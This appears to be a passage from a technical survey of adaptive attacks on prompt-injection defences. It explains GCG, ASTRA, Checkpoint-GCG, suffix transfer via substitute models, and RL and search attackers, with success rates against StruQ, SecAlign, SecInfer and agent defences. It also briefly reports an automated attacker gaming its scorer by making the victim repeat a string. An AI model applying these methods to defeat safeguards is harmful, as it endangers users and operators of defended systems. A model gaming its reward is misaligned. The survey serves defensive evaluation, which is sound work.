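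Another experiment in the paper, which did not use gradients, shows how much the missing information can matter. GPT-4.1 wrote five new attacks in each of 100 rounds, using the replies to earlier ones. When a judge that saw only the replies chose the best attacks, leakage rose slightly but stayed fairly low. The researchers then chose from the same attacks by comparing the replies with the real system prompt. By round 90, the similarity between the best replies and the real prompt reached about 0.67, compared with an average of 0.13 for the benchmark attacks.

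These figures are not directly comparable, because one comes from the best of hundreds of attempts and the other is an average. Most of the leaks were also paraphrases, not exact copies. But the attacks that caused the leaks already existed, and the judge had failed to pick them out. A real attacker who sent them would have received the leaked text, even without knowing which reply was accurate.

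The same problem can arise in a prompt-injection test if the attacker has to guess the user's request. A low attack success rate may then be a fair estimate of the risk from an outsider, but it does not show that the model ignores injections.

### Checks on a failed attack

A few checks can reveal a weak attack, though passing them does not prove that the attack is strong. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers had begun to treat the five signs from Athalye and colleagues as a conclusive test. Some defences that add random noise can mask gradients without showing all the signs. With that limitation in mind, a reader should look for the following evidence:

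1. The attack breaks the base model. If it fails there too, or does worse than a handwritten injection, as RedVisor's GCG attack did, the fault probably lies in the attack. Success on a related defence is also useful evidence. In the tests by Pandya and colleagues, GCG succeeded in 23 of 40 cases on a Llama-3 model defended with StruQ and 5 of 40 on one defended with SecAlign, so a basic error in the attack program is unlikely to explain the lower figure.

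2. The loss falls during the run. A loss that hardly changes suggests a template error, a poor start or an uninformative gradient. If the loss falls close to zero but the attack still fails, the target string or the scoring is probably wrong.

3. Success rises with the budget. Pandya and colleagues recommend reporting results at several budgets, since a strong defence should hold up even when the attacker gets many more tokens. If the ASR is still climbing at the largest budget, the test stopped too early. If it stays flat from the beginning, the search may be stuck.

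4. The tester tries several random starting texts. Pandya and colleagues also suggest testing searches that change more than one token at a time.

5. Random search with the same number of exact tests does no better. If it does better, the gradient is misleading the attacker. If the two are equal, as they were in the experiment above, the gradient is adding nothing, and the tester should try another loss or optimiser.

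6. An attacker with more knowledge or a larger budget never does worse. GCG failed this check on the SecPO version of Llama, where a search that saw only replies did better. In such a case, the white-box ASR is at least as high as the better of the two results.

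## Attacks designed around a particular defence

Standard GCG almost never succeeded against SecAlign in its developers' own tests. Yang and colleagues give the published attack success rates as 0% for the SecAlign version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 1% for the Mistral-7B-Instruct version, compared with 4% and 15% for StruQ on the same models. Pandya and colleagues give a much higher GCG success rate against StruQ, about 60%.

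A mistake in the test program may explain some of the lowest figures. Yang and colleagues found that the program computed GCG's loss with one prompt template and scored the replies with another. They trained their own copies of the defended models with the released code and repeated the test on 50 AlpacaFarm items. GCG reached 6% and 18% against SecAlign, and 42% and 88% against StruQ, although another table in the same paper gives 26% instead of 42% for StruQ on Llama-3.

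Even in the repeated test, standard GCG failed on 47 of the 50 items against SecAlign on Llama-3. Two groups then built stronger attacks around GCG's token-by-token search. Pandya's group used a different loss, and Yang's group started the search from a better text.

### Redirecting the model's attention

ASTRA, an attack by Pandya and colleagues, relies on a defended model still being able to follow instructions. The model would follow the injected instruction if it were the only text in the input, because printing a word is a harmless request. ASTRA therefore searches for tokens that draw the model's attention to the injected instruction and away from the rest of the input, including the user's request.

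The loss measures how far the model is from that state:

attention loss = Σ w_h (1 − a_h)

The sum runs over the attention heads. For head h, w_h is the head's importance, and a_h is the share of its attention that falls on the injected instruction when the model is about to write its reply. Attention to the optimised tokens does not count towards a_h, because the model has to read the instruction, not the meaningless text around it. If the target string has several tokens, the attack adds up the loss at each of them.

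To find the important heads, researchers usually switch heads off one at a time and watch the output, which is slow in a model with more than a thousand of them. ASTRA estimates their importance from gradients. On a set of ordinary prompts, it calculates how much the log-probability of "Hacked" would change if each of a head's attention weights changed slightly. It adds up the sizes of these effects for each head, then averages the totals over the prompts. Most heads have very little effect on the target, so ASTRA ignores the lowest-scoring 75%.

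Suppose head A has an importance of 0.1 and puts 80% of its attention on the injected instruction, while head B has an importance of 2 and puts 10% there. The loss is 0.1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.9 = 1.82. Moving all of A's attention to the instruction would lower the loss by only 0.02, but raising B's share from 10% to 30% would lower it by 0.4. The search therefore favours replacements that affect B.

Pandya and colleagues also tried weighting only the first layer, weighting only the last layer, weighting all heads equally, and weighting every head by its importance without ignoring any. None of these did as well. The importance measure records the size of each head's effect but not its direction, so ASTRA may also push on heads where more attention to the instruction would make "Hacked" less likely.

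A model can attend to an instruction without following it, so ASTRA uses the attention loss only to find a good starting text. In the published runs, the search minimised this loss for 350 iterations. The attack then selected the text from this phase that gave "Hacked" the highest probability and ran ordinary GCG on it for 150 iterations. The table compares ASTRA with 500 iterations of GCG on models defended with SecAlign.

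| Optimised tokens (before + after the instruction) | Llama-3-8B: GCG | Llama-3-8B: ASTRA | Mistral-7B: GCG | Mistral-7B: ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (0 + 20) | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 (5 + 20) | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 (10 + 20) | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 (15 + 20) | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

ASTRA did better than GCG in all eight comparisons. Both attacks used the same 40 items, starting texts and number of candidates per iteration. At 20 tokens on Llama-3, ASTRA succeeded on 8 items and GCG on 5, a difference that could easily be luck because the results of a single run depend so much on the starting text. At 25 tokens the counts are 23 and 13, which is harder to attribute to luck. On Mistral, ASTRA's lead shrinks from 42.5 percentage points at 20 tokens to 12.5 at 35, so an attacker who can use enough tokens can achieve most of ASTRA's success rate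 with GCG alone.

ASTRA also took roughly twice as long as GCG for the same number of evaluations, because it has to extract and process the attention weights. The memory needed for these weights grows with the square of the input length. Pandya and colleagues selected 50 items but could not run the attack on 10 of them because of hardware limits. If those were the longest inputs, as seems likely, the results provide little evidence about long documents, where the researchers expect an attacker to have the greatest advantage.

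Against StruQ, GCG alone broke 23 of the 40 items on Llama-3 and 28 on Mistral with 20 tokens. The researchers then ran ASTRA on the remaining items and broke 8 of 17 on Llama-3 and 10 of 12 on Mistral. Together the two attacks broke 77.5% of the items on Llama-3 and 95% on Mistral. However, the harder items were attacked twice, and a second GCG run from a new starting text might also have broken some of them.

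### Following the defence through its training

Checkpoint-GCG, from Yang and colleagues, keeps the ordinary target loss. It uses the checkpoints that the developer saved during defensive training to lead the search gradually from the base model to the defended one:

1. Run GCG on the base model, starting from a row of 20 exclamation marks, until it finds a suffix that works.
2. Load the next selected checkpoint and continue the search from that suffix, for up to 1,000 steps.
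3. Move on to the next checkpoint when the suffix works again. If the best loss has barely changed for 250 steps, move on anyway with the best suffix so far.
4. Repeat until the search reaches the finished model, where the suffix has to succeed for the attack to count.

For one item, the researchers plotted the probability of the target string throughout the search. It often dropped when the search moved to a new checkpoint, and a few replacements brought it back up. Ordinary GCG, started from scratch on each checkpoint with the same number of steps, made progress on the early checkpoints, but its success probability soon settled near zero.

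SecAlign's training on Llama-3 produced 898 checkpoints. The main experiments used the 102 with the largest training gradients, because the model was changing most at those points. In a trial on 20 items, both the 102 checkpoints and the full set broke every item, but the 102 took an average of 3,077 steps instead of 4,228. Using 64 checkpoints was also enough, but with 12 the ASR fell to 45%. If the checkpoints are too far apart, the model changes too much between them for the suffix from one to be a useful start for the next.

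The next table gives the ASR on 50 AlpacaFarm items. For the equal-steps column, Yang and colleagues ran ordinary GCG on the finished model for as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG used on the same item.

| Defended model | GCG, 500 steps | GCG, equal steps | Checkpoint-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama-3-8B | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| StruQ, Mistral-7B | 88% | 90% | 100% |
| StruQ, Qwen2-1.5B | 48% | 52% | 90% |
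| SecAlign, Llama-3-8B | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| SecAlign, Mistral-7B | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| SecAlign, Qwen2-1.5B | 32% | 32% | 84% |

The equal-steps control rules out the simplest explanation for the difference, that Checkpoint-GCG searches for longer. The 96% figure comes from only 50 items, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 87% to 99%, but sampling error could not plausibly explain the gap with ordinary GCG on the SecAlign models.

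The control doesn't show whether using the extra steps for several fresh starts would have worked better. Yang and colleagues tried restarting GCG from new random text whenever it got stuck, and its ASR on the SecAlign Llama model stayed at 6%. But they limited this test to 500 steps and counted a run as stuck only after 250 steps without progress, which left time for one restart at most. The average Checkpoint-GCG attack on this model took about as much computation as six standard runs. If six runs each had an independent 6% chance of success, at least one would succeed 31% of the time, well above 6% but still far below 88%.

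Other changes to GCG helped less. Starting from a suffix that had already worked on another item raised the ASR to 16%, as did replacing several tokens at once. Starting from repeated copies of the target word made no difference.

### Why the checkpoints help

Defensive training makes the attacker's target string less likely, but each training step has only a small effect. Write f(s; θ) for the log-probability of the target string when the suffix is s and the model's parameters are θ. After one training step,

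f(s; θ_new) ≈ f(s; θ) − η ∇f · ∇ℓ

where ℓ is the loss that the defence minimises in training and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The two gradients are taken with respect to the model's parameters, not the input. They should point in similar directions, because the training penalises the replies that an attacker wants. Their product is then positive, and the target becomes slightly less likely with each step.

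Suppose a suffix has a loss of 0.3 at one checkpoint, so the target has a probability of 74%. If the loss rises to 0.8 at the next checkpoint, the probability falls to 45%, and a few token replacements may be enough to repair the suffix. If the attacker instead moved the original suffix straight from the base model to the finished one, its loss might be 12, a probability of about 0.0006%, and no single replacement would make much visible difference to the outcome.

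This works all the way through only if the best suffix also changes gradually as the parameters change. Yang and colleagues assume that it does, and present the argument as an intuition, not a proof. The assumption is strong for text, because the best suffixes for two consecutive checkpoints could have no tokens in common. The high success rates suggest that good suffixes, if not the best ones, usually still work on the next checkpoint after small changes.

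The researchers also tested how the suffix that the search had reached at each checkpoint affects attention in the finished SecAlign model. Suffixes from the first few checkpoints had little effect. Between roughly the 10th and the 50th training step, they drew attention away from the user's prompt and towards the attacker's text. The search also spent most of its steps in this period. Checkpoint-GCG thus does something similar to what ASTRA does deliberately. The evidence is somewhat one-sided, however, because the researchers measured only attention heads already known to respond to injections, and only in successful attacks.

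The checkpoints also help a search that does not use gradients. BEAST keeps several candidate texts and extends the most promising ones. Run directly on the SecAlign Llama model, it broke none of 20 items, but it broke 80% of them after Yang and colleagues adapted it to work through the checkpoints. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the sequence of easier models, and a developer can probably combine that sequence with whichever search algorithm is strongest.

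A GCG step took about three seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, so 3,077 steps take a little over two and a half hours and a standard 500-step run takes 25 minutes. Almost half of the successful attacks on the SecAlign Llama model needed fewer than 1,000 steps in total. These run times are practical for a developer testing a few dozen items. The checkpoints take no extra work to produce, though they take up storage.

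### From the auditor to an outside attacker

Checkpoint-GCG's success proves that SecAlign's models have weaknesses that ordinary GCG missed, but an attacker, who doesn't have the checkpoints, may not be able to find and use them. Yang and colleagues still argue that the weaknesses are a practical threat. Their evidence is good for an attacker who has the defended model's weights, but less complete for one who does not.

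An attacker with both the base and defended weights can use averages of the two in place of the checkpoints. When Yang and colleagues ran the step-by-step attack through 51 averaged models for SecAlign on Llama-3, it succeeded on 18 of 20 items. It took 1,205 steps on average, fewer than half as many as with the real checkpoints.

The 90% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 97%. Small samples can also be unusually easy, since attacks using the real checkpoints broke all 20 items in one sample but only 88% of a sample of 50. Even so, the lower end of the interval is far above anything ordinary GCG achieved on this model. Lacking the checkpoints is therefore not much of an obstacle for an attacker who can download both sets of weights, as anyone can for Meta-SecAlign.

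An attacker who cannot get the defended weights can train a substitute with the same public method and save checkpoints during training. Yang and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They optimised one universal suffix for ten user prompts and tried it on Meta-SecAlign-8B, which is based on the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and uses a newer version of the defence. The suffix worked in 63.9% of cases, although the attack used neither the target model's weights nor its replies. A suffix optimised with ordinary GCG on the same substitute never worked.

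The suffix was also a good starting point for an attacker with the weights of Meta-SecAlign-8B. After five more GCG steps on that model, it worked on 78.3% of 198 prompts that the search had not used. An attack that started from the ordinary GCG suffix ran for 5,000 steps and did not produce a suffix that worked on any of them.

These results depend on the attacker choosing the right kind of substitute model. When Yang and colleagues used defended Mistral or Qwen models as the substitute, the suffix never worked on Meta-SecAlign-8B. The successful transfer was between two similarly named models from the same developer, protected by two versions of the same defence. An attacker would need to know or guess which model the victim's product was built on.

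On the Llama substitute itself, the universal suffix from Checkpoint-GCG worked on 75.3% of the 198 unseen AlpacaFarm prompts. Ordinary GCG found no suffix that worked on any of them, whether it ran for 500 steps per training prompt or for as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG. The Checkpoint-GCG suffix worked on 40% of 500 items from the more varied SEP benchmark. The equivalent suffixes for the SecAlign versions of Mistral and Qwen worked on 88.6% and 78.8% of the SEP items, so the drop on Llama is not typical.

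On the same Llama model, lengthening the universal suffix from 20 to 25 and then 30 tokens reduced success on unseen AlpacaFarm prompts from 75.3% to 64.1% and then 45.5%, although every suffix worked on all ten training prompts. The longer suffixes probably overfitted those ten prompts. Longer texts did better when Pandya and colleagues optimised a separate one for each prompt, so the advice to test larger token budgets applies mainly to attackers who know the prompt. A tester who optimises a universal suffix should also try more training prompts.

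Universal attacks on StruQ depended less on the checkpoints. Given the same number of steps as Checkpoint-GCG, ordinary GCG found a suffix for StruQ on Llama-3 that worked on 74.2% of the unseen AlpacaFarm prompts, compared with 88.9% for Checkpoint-GCG. An attacker with the StruQ weights and enough time to run those steps could therefore have succeeded on most of these prompts without checkpoints or any substitute for them.

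Later work also supports the claim that an audit can anticipate better attacks. The audit had indicated that a better search would succeed against this kind of defence, and the algorithms from the *Claudini* study then broke Meta-SecAlign without using checkpoints or a related suffix.

### How far the results extend beyond one word

The goal of most of these attacks was to make the model begin its reply with "Hacked", a short target that is the same for every item. Yang and colleagues had the model generate at most four tokens when checking a suffix. This shows whether the reply begins with that word, but not what the model would do next. A real attacker may instead want a tool call with several correct arguments.

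SEP is a useful second test because its items have different injected instructions and target phrases. Yang and colleagues optimised a separate suffix for each of 20 SEP items against SecAlign on Llama-3. Checkpoint-GCG succeeded on 80% of them, compared with 15% for ordinary GCG with the same number of steps. The attack is therefore not limited to one word or one injected sentence, but the sample is small and the attacker still knew the target phrase in advance.

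More varied evidence comes from *SecInfer*, whose researchers used Meta-SecAlign as a comparison for their own defence. They injected eight kinds of task, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarisation, into six kinds of user task. The strongest handwritten attack had an ASR of zero against Meta-SecAlign for all six. The results for GCG were very different:

| User's task | GCG on undefended Llama-3.1-8B | GCG on Meta-SecAlign |
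|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 69% | 63% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 59% | 54% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 61% | 57% |
| Questions about stories (NarrativeQA) | 78% | 47% |
| Questions about a paragraph (SQuAD) | 84% | 25% |
| Factual questions with sources (SimpleQA) | 85% | 37% |

The ASR here is the model's score on the injected task, so a model that always obeyed the attacker but made mistakes would still score below 100%. Meta-SecAlign gave almost no protection against GCG on the first three user tasks but helped a good deal on the other three. *SecInfer* proposes a competing defence, so its researchers had an interest in showing that Meta-SecAlign was weak. But their results, like those of the attacks on the "Hacked" target, show that a defence's success against handwritten injections was a poor guide to its success against optimised ones.

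These tests make it unlikely that the vulnerability is specific to the word "Hacked", but none of them shows that a gradient attack can make a defended agent carry out a long sequence of actions.

### Defences with several parts

StruQ and SecAlign put nearly all their protection into one model, so an attacker has one set of weights to optimise against. SecInfer combines several components. It asks the model for five replies to the same input, each time adding a reasoning instruction drawn at random from a small set. If the user's task has a fixed list of possible answers, it discards any reply that gives none of them and takes a majority vote among the rest. For other tasks, it groups similar replies and shows one from each group to a second model, the judge, which picks the one that best fits the user's request.

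An attack on one component of a defence can look weak because the other components still work, so testing each component separately can miss a strong combined attack. Suppose a defence generates five replies and a judge picks one. If the judge always picks a clean reply when there is one, a text that corrupts each reply with an independent probability of 70% succeeds only when all five are corrupted, which happens 17% of the time. A different text might corrupt each reply only 10% of the time but make the judge choose a corrupted reply in 60% of the cases where both kinds are present. That attack would succeed about 25% of the time. A text that corrupted each reply 70% of the time and also made the judge choose a corrupted reply in 60% of the mixed cases would succeed 67% of the time.

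*SecInfer* designs six adaptive attacks. The table shows each attack's highest ASR across the six user tasks, and the defended system's accuracy on news topics during the attack. Without an attack, that accuracy was 86%.

| What the attack tried to do | Method | Highest ASR | Accuracy on news topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage the model from reasoning | Handwritten | 0% | 71% |
| Corrupt many replies without knowing the reasoning instructions | GCG | 3% | 52% |
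| Mislead the judge through the reply it reads | Handwritten | 0% | 70% |
| Mislead both the answering model and the judge | Optimised in two stages | 3% | 69% |
| Corrupt many replies by rewriting the whole document | GCG | 5% | 0% |
| Corrupt many replies, knowing the reasoning instructions | GCG | 6% | 3% |

To corrupt many replies at once, the researchers looked for one text that lowered the total target loss over several reasoning instructions, the same idea as a universal suffix. An attacker who did not know the real instructions used substitute ones.

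The low ASRs are encouraging, but some follow almost automatically from the design. Every attack scored zero on the three tasks with a fixed list of answers. The injected tasks asked for answers such as "spam", which are not on the user's list, so the system would discard them even if all five replies gave the attacker's answer. The three free-text tasks are a harder test, and all the successful attacks in the table were on them.

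The filter gives no such protection when the attacker wants an answer that is on the list. In one test, the user's task and the injected task were both sentiment analysis, so "Negative" was a valid answer whether or not the attack had worked. The ASR was 90% without SecInfer and 79% with it. *SecInfer* acknowledges this limitation and points out that such an attacker does not need to inject an instruction, since changing the text of the review can be enough to change the answer. This is partly a different problem from prompt injection, but the user still gets the answer the attacker wanted.

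The accuracy column shows that accuracy on news topics fell to 3% when the attacker knew the reasoning instructions, although the attacker's own task almost never succeeded. An attacker who only wanted to stop the assistant from working would have achieved that. The result for rewriting the whole document is less informative, because no defence can help the assistant answer questions about text that the attacker has destroyed.

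Keeping the reasoning instructions secret helped to preserve accuracy under attack, which was 52% when the attacker didn't know them and 3% when the attacker did. Secrecy made little difference to the attack success rate. The paper prints the five instructions used in the experiments, so an operator who wants this benefit has to write new ones and keep them private.

None of the six attacks combined the strongest knowledge of every component. The attack that used the real reasoning instructions did not try to mislead the judge. The attack that targeted both the answering model and the judge first optimised an instruction for the judge, then optimised a text to make the answering model repeat that instruction and complete the injected task. This attack was not designed to work across the different reasoning instructions. If it succeeded with only one of them, most of the five replies could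 still be clean.

A fuller test would optimise one text against both the answering model, under all the real reasoning instructions, and the judge's final choice. As with RedVisor's generated analysis, the gradient does not pass cleanly from one model to the other, but the tester could use the separate losses to suggest candidates and keep those that most often changed the complete system's final answer. *SecInfer* lists stronger adaptive attacks as future work, so the 6% in the table is best read as the most these six attacks achieved.

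## Adaptive attacks that do not use gradients

An attacker who has the weights can also use any attack that needs only the model's replies. The strongest attack may be one of these, as it was for the SecPO version of Llama. Most of the evidence comes from Nasr and colleagues, who in October 2025 published attacks on twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Almost none of these attacks used gradients.

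### The attack loop

Nasr and colleagues describe an adaptive attack as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores each by how close it comes to success, selects the most promising, and updates the method that generates the next candidates. GCG fits this description because it uses the gradient to propose candidates and the exact loss to score them.

A language model or a person can propose changes to the attack instead. Either can rewrite a whole sentence at once, which can make progress where a search that changes one token at a time gets stuck.

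In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacker is a language model that is trained on its own attempts. In each session, it writes an injection, receives the defended system's reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. The session's result is the best of the five scores. The researchers ran 32 sessions for each test case and updated the attacking model's weights with GRPO, a training method that compares each session's result with the group average. If four sessions score 2, 3, 3 and 8, the average is 4, so training makes the texts from the last session more likely and those from the other three less likely.

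Besides the victim's replies, this attacker received the methodology section of the paper that described the defence. Against StruQ, its score depended on the probability the model assigned to the target string, which requires access to output probabilities.

The search version improves a pool of texts without changing the attacking model's weights. In each round, Google's Gemini-2.5 Pro reads some earlier attempts with their results and writes new candidates. A second model reads the victim's output and rates each attempt from 1 to 10. The program groups the texts by length and diversity and keeps the best one in each group, so that one early success does not displace other ideas. Each search could query the victim up to 800 times.

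Nasr and colleagues tested human attacks through an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised their text. The organisers did not tell them which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

### Results for the twelve defences

The researchers ran the search against eight defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent with tools such as email and a calendar reads text planted by an attacker. They used 80 test cases. The table covers seven of these defences, each added to two ordinary models. The static attack is a single handwritten template that comes with the benchmark.

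| Family | Defence | Gemini-2.5 Pro: static | Gemini-2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: static | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Prompt wording | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt wording | Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Detector | Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| Detector | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Detector | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
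| Detector | Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The eighth defence, Meta-SecAlign, is itself a model. Its developers had reported an ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search reached 96%.

Nasr and colleagues summarise the results for spotlighting and prompt sandwiching as attack success rates "as low as 1%" for static attacks and above 95% for search. The 1% comes from spotlighting on the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign, which followed the static template only 5% of the time without spotlighting, so most of the apparent protection came from the model itself. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, spotlighting lowered the static attack's success rate by just two percentage points.

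GPT-5 Mini never followed the static template, so any defence added to it would have earned a perfect score on that test, yet the search broke the undefended model in 75% of cases. GPT-5 Mini is also the main exception to the paper's conclusions. Spotlighting cut the search's success rate on this model from 75% to 47%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance with 80 cases, although Nasr and colleagues write that prompt-wording defences such as spotlighting add no robustness. They expect that several searches per case would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they do not report that test.

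PIGuard held up better than the other detectors, but it lowered Gemini-2.5 Pro's score on ordinary AgentDojo tasks from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard left that score almost unchanged but stopped few attacks.

Combining two defences did not reliably help. The search succeeded in 99% of cases against Meta-SecAlign combined with spotlighting, 94% with Protect AI and 64% with PIGuard. This matters because companies rarely rely on a single defence. Microsoft, for example, uses spotlighting with hardened system prompts and a detection service, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

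Against Gemini-2.5 Pro, the search took a median of 13 to 46 queries to first succeed, depending on the defence. That is far fewer than GCG needs, although each GCG evaluation takes much less compute than running an agent and having other models write and rate the attacks. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The attacks they found used no strategy that was new to the researchers.

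Reinforcement learning broke the remaining four defences:

- StruQ, a training defence, failed in every case. The attacker put its text before the data instead of after it, and usually imitated a system message.
- Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, also failed every time.
- RPO, which adds an optimised prompt to resist jailbreaks, failed in 98% of cases.
- DataSentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. The attacker made the protected system perform the injected task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as a system with no defence.

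RPO was the only defence that Nasr and colleagues also attacked with gradients. Standard GCG reached 96%, too close to 98% to rank the two methods. They call current gradient attacks "still unreliable" and recommend attacks that work directly on text. That advice may be sound, but they did not test it on prompt injection, where they report no gradient attacks on defences. Their paper also predates the stronger gradient-based algorithms from the *Claudini* study.

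Nasr and colleagues left designs such as CaMeL out of the twelve defences they tested, because the attack would be bound to fail in most of their test cases. These designs fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted data.

Automated attackers can also exploit the scoring. In one run against StruQ, the attacking model could choose which word the victim should print. It learned to repeat a string many times, which made the victim likely to echo it and raised the score without revealing anything about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their reported attacks by hand.

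### People against the search

Nasr and colleagues compared the competition with the search on 29 shared scenarios. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison favours the people, because the search had one run per scenario while the competition had up to several hundred participants. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. The search was therefore about as good as a strong individual, and its results vary so much between runs that a few restarts might have put it ahead.

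The competition's rates per submission are harder to interpret. On Gemini-2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without spotlighting and 43.7% succeeded with it. Spotlighting probably did not make the model easier to attack. The organisers awarded prizes for the shortest working text, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and a few of them could raise the rate considerably. For a tester, the useful result is that people got past every defence in the competition.

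### A gradient attack on agents

Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues broke eight agent defences with gradient-based attacks in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They assumed white-box access to the agent and the defence, and adapted GCG and a related method to each defence. The defences included detectors, warnings in the prompt, sandwiching, paraphrasing the untrusted text, and fine-tuning on failed attacks.

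The tests used 100 cases and two small open models. Every adapted attack succeeded more than half the time. The original handwritten injections succeeded in 56% of cases on an undefended Vicuna-7B agent and 9% on a Llama-3 agent.

On the Llama agent, a suffix optimised with no defence in mind succeeded in 8% of cases when the defence paraphrased the text, while a suffix optimised for that defence succeeded in 54%. Against a filter that flags improbable text, adapting the suffix raised the success rate from 22% to 61%. A low success rate for ordinary GCG against such defences mostly shows that the tester did not adapt the attack.

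The experiments also exposed a limit of the target string. Some of the attacks needed two actions, one to collect the user's private data and another to send it to the attacker. Zhan and colleagues optimised their text only to make the agent start the first action. On Vicuna, the average success rate for that action rose from 48% under the defences to 90%. Among the agents that took the first action, the share that went on to send the data rose less, from 64% to 75%, and was still below the 81% measured with no defence or optimisation. (The Llama agent improved more at this step, but so few defended runs had reached it that the comparison means little.)

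A search that scores complete runs does not have this limitation. Its scorer can take into account everything the agent did and rate a text higher for getting the agent through both steps, even though nobody could have written the whole exchange in advance as a target string.

### Attackers that adapt over several rounds

Later work has given language models more chances to revise their attacks. *IterInject* (2026), for example, starts with 27 strategies drawn from a public attack competition. One model revises the injection using a structured diagnosis of why the last attempt failed, and the program adds new starting texts based on the failures.

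Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much the extra rounds help the attacker. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios, in which three attacking models face three defending models. The attacker sees the defender's earlier replies, but the defender does not remember previous attempts. The ASR was between 0% and 1% on the attacker's first attempt, and between 8.3% and 19.0% over 15 rounds.

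Those figures combine the benefit of learning from replies with the benefit of having more attempts. Even without learning anything, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts. A control with 15 unrelated attempts would separate the two effects. Either way, a test that allows one attempt per scenario gives a poor estimate of the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

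The benchmark also shows that a single attacker can miss successful attacks and that an average can hide large differences between models. Together, the three attacking models found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them alone. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Claude and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4.

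An adaptive attacker can change which defence looks better. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compared two ways of training a model to behave the same with and without an injection, one by matching its outputs and the other by matching its internal states. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, static attacks from one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time against output training and 29.6% against internal-state training. When the researchers trained a reinforcement-learning attacker against each defended model, it succeeded 57.4% of the time against output training and 37.0% against internal-state training.

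The adaptive test used AlpacaFarm, while the two static figures come from a different benchmark, so the change of task may explain some of the reversal. But Shah and colleagues report that output training also led in the static tests overall. A developer who chose between the two methods on static results would have picked output training, which did worse against an attacker trained to beat it.

### What a closed-model developer reports

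Outsiders cannot run gradient attacks on a closed model, so they depend heavily on the developer's own tests. Claude Opus 5's developer, Anthropic, published three adaptive tests in the model's July 2026 system card, a report that accompanies a model's release. The table gives results for the model with extended reasoning turned on. A scenario counts as broken if any attempt succeeds.

| Setting | How the attacker adapted | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
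|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Optimised on earlier models, then transferred | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | Optimised directly on the test cases | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Web browser | Attacks by professional testers | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The coding and computer-use tests used Shade, an attack tool from the security company Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight. Anthropic has the model's weights, but none of the three tests, as the card describes them, uses gradients.

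In the coding test, fewer than one attempt in a hundred succeeded, but 200 attempts were enough to break about a third of the scenarios. The first figure is more relevant to an operator worried about a stray injected email, and the second to one facing a persistent attacker.

Anthropic calls its threat model deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually can't practise on the exact scenario or make hundreds of attempts without being noticed. That description is reasonable for the computer-use test. The coding attacker, however, never optimised against Opus 5, so its result measures transfer from older models. The same attacker broke 23 of the 40 scenarios on the previous model, Opus 4.8. If it had practised on Opus 4.8, the comparison makes Opus 5 look better than it would against an attacker optimised against Opus 5.

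The computer-use results are better evidence of progress. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that Anthropic's February card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave an attack success rate of 78.6% within 200 attempts on a similar test, which equals 11 out of 14. If Anthropic used the same 14 cases, the number of cases broken fell from 11 to 1 in five months. The same card reported no successful attacks in a coding test, so a low rate in one setting is weak evidence about another.

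The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026) reported a zero percent attack success rate for browser agents. In the system card, that figure applies only with "auto mode" on, which adds one safeguard that inspects incoming text and another that blocks dangerous actions. Without these safeguards, attackers broke 11 scenarios. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is encouraging for layered defences and much better than what Nasr and colleagues found for the combinations they tested. But a true rate of about 2% on similar scenarios could also produce this result, and the testers had only ten attempts at each scenario.

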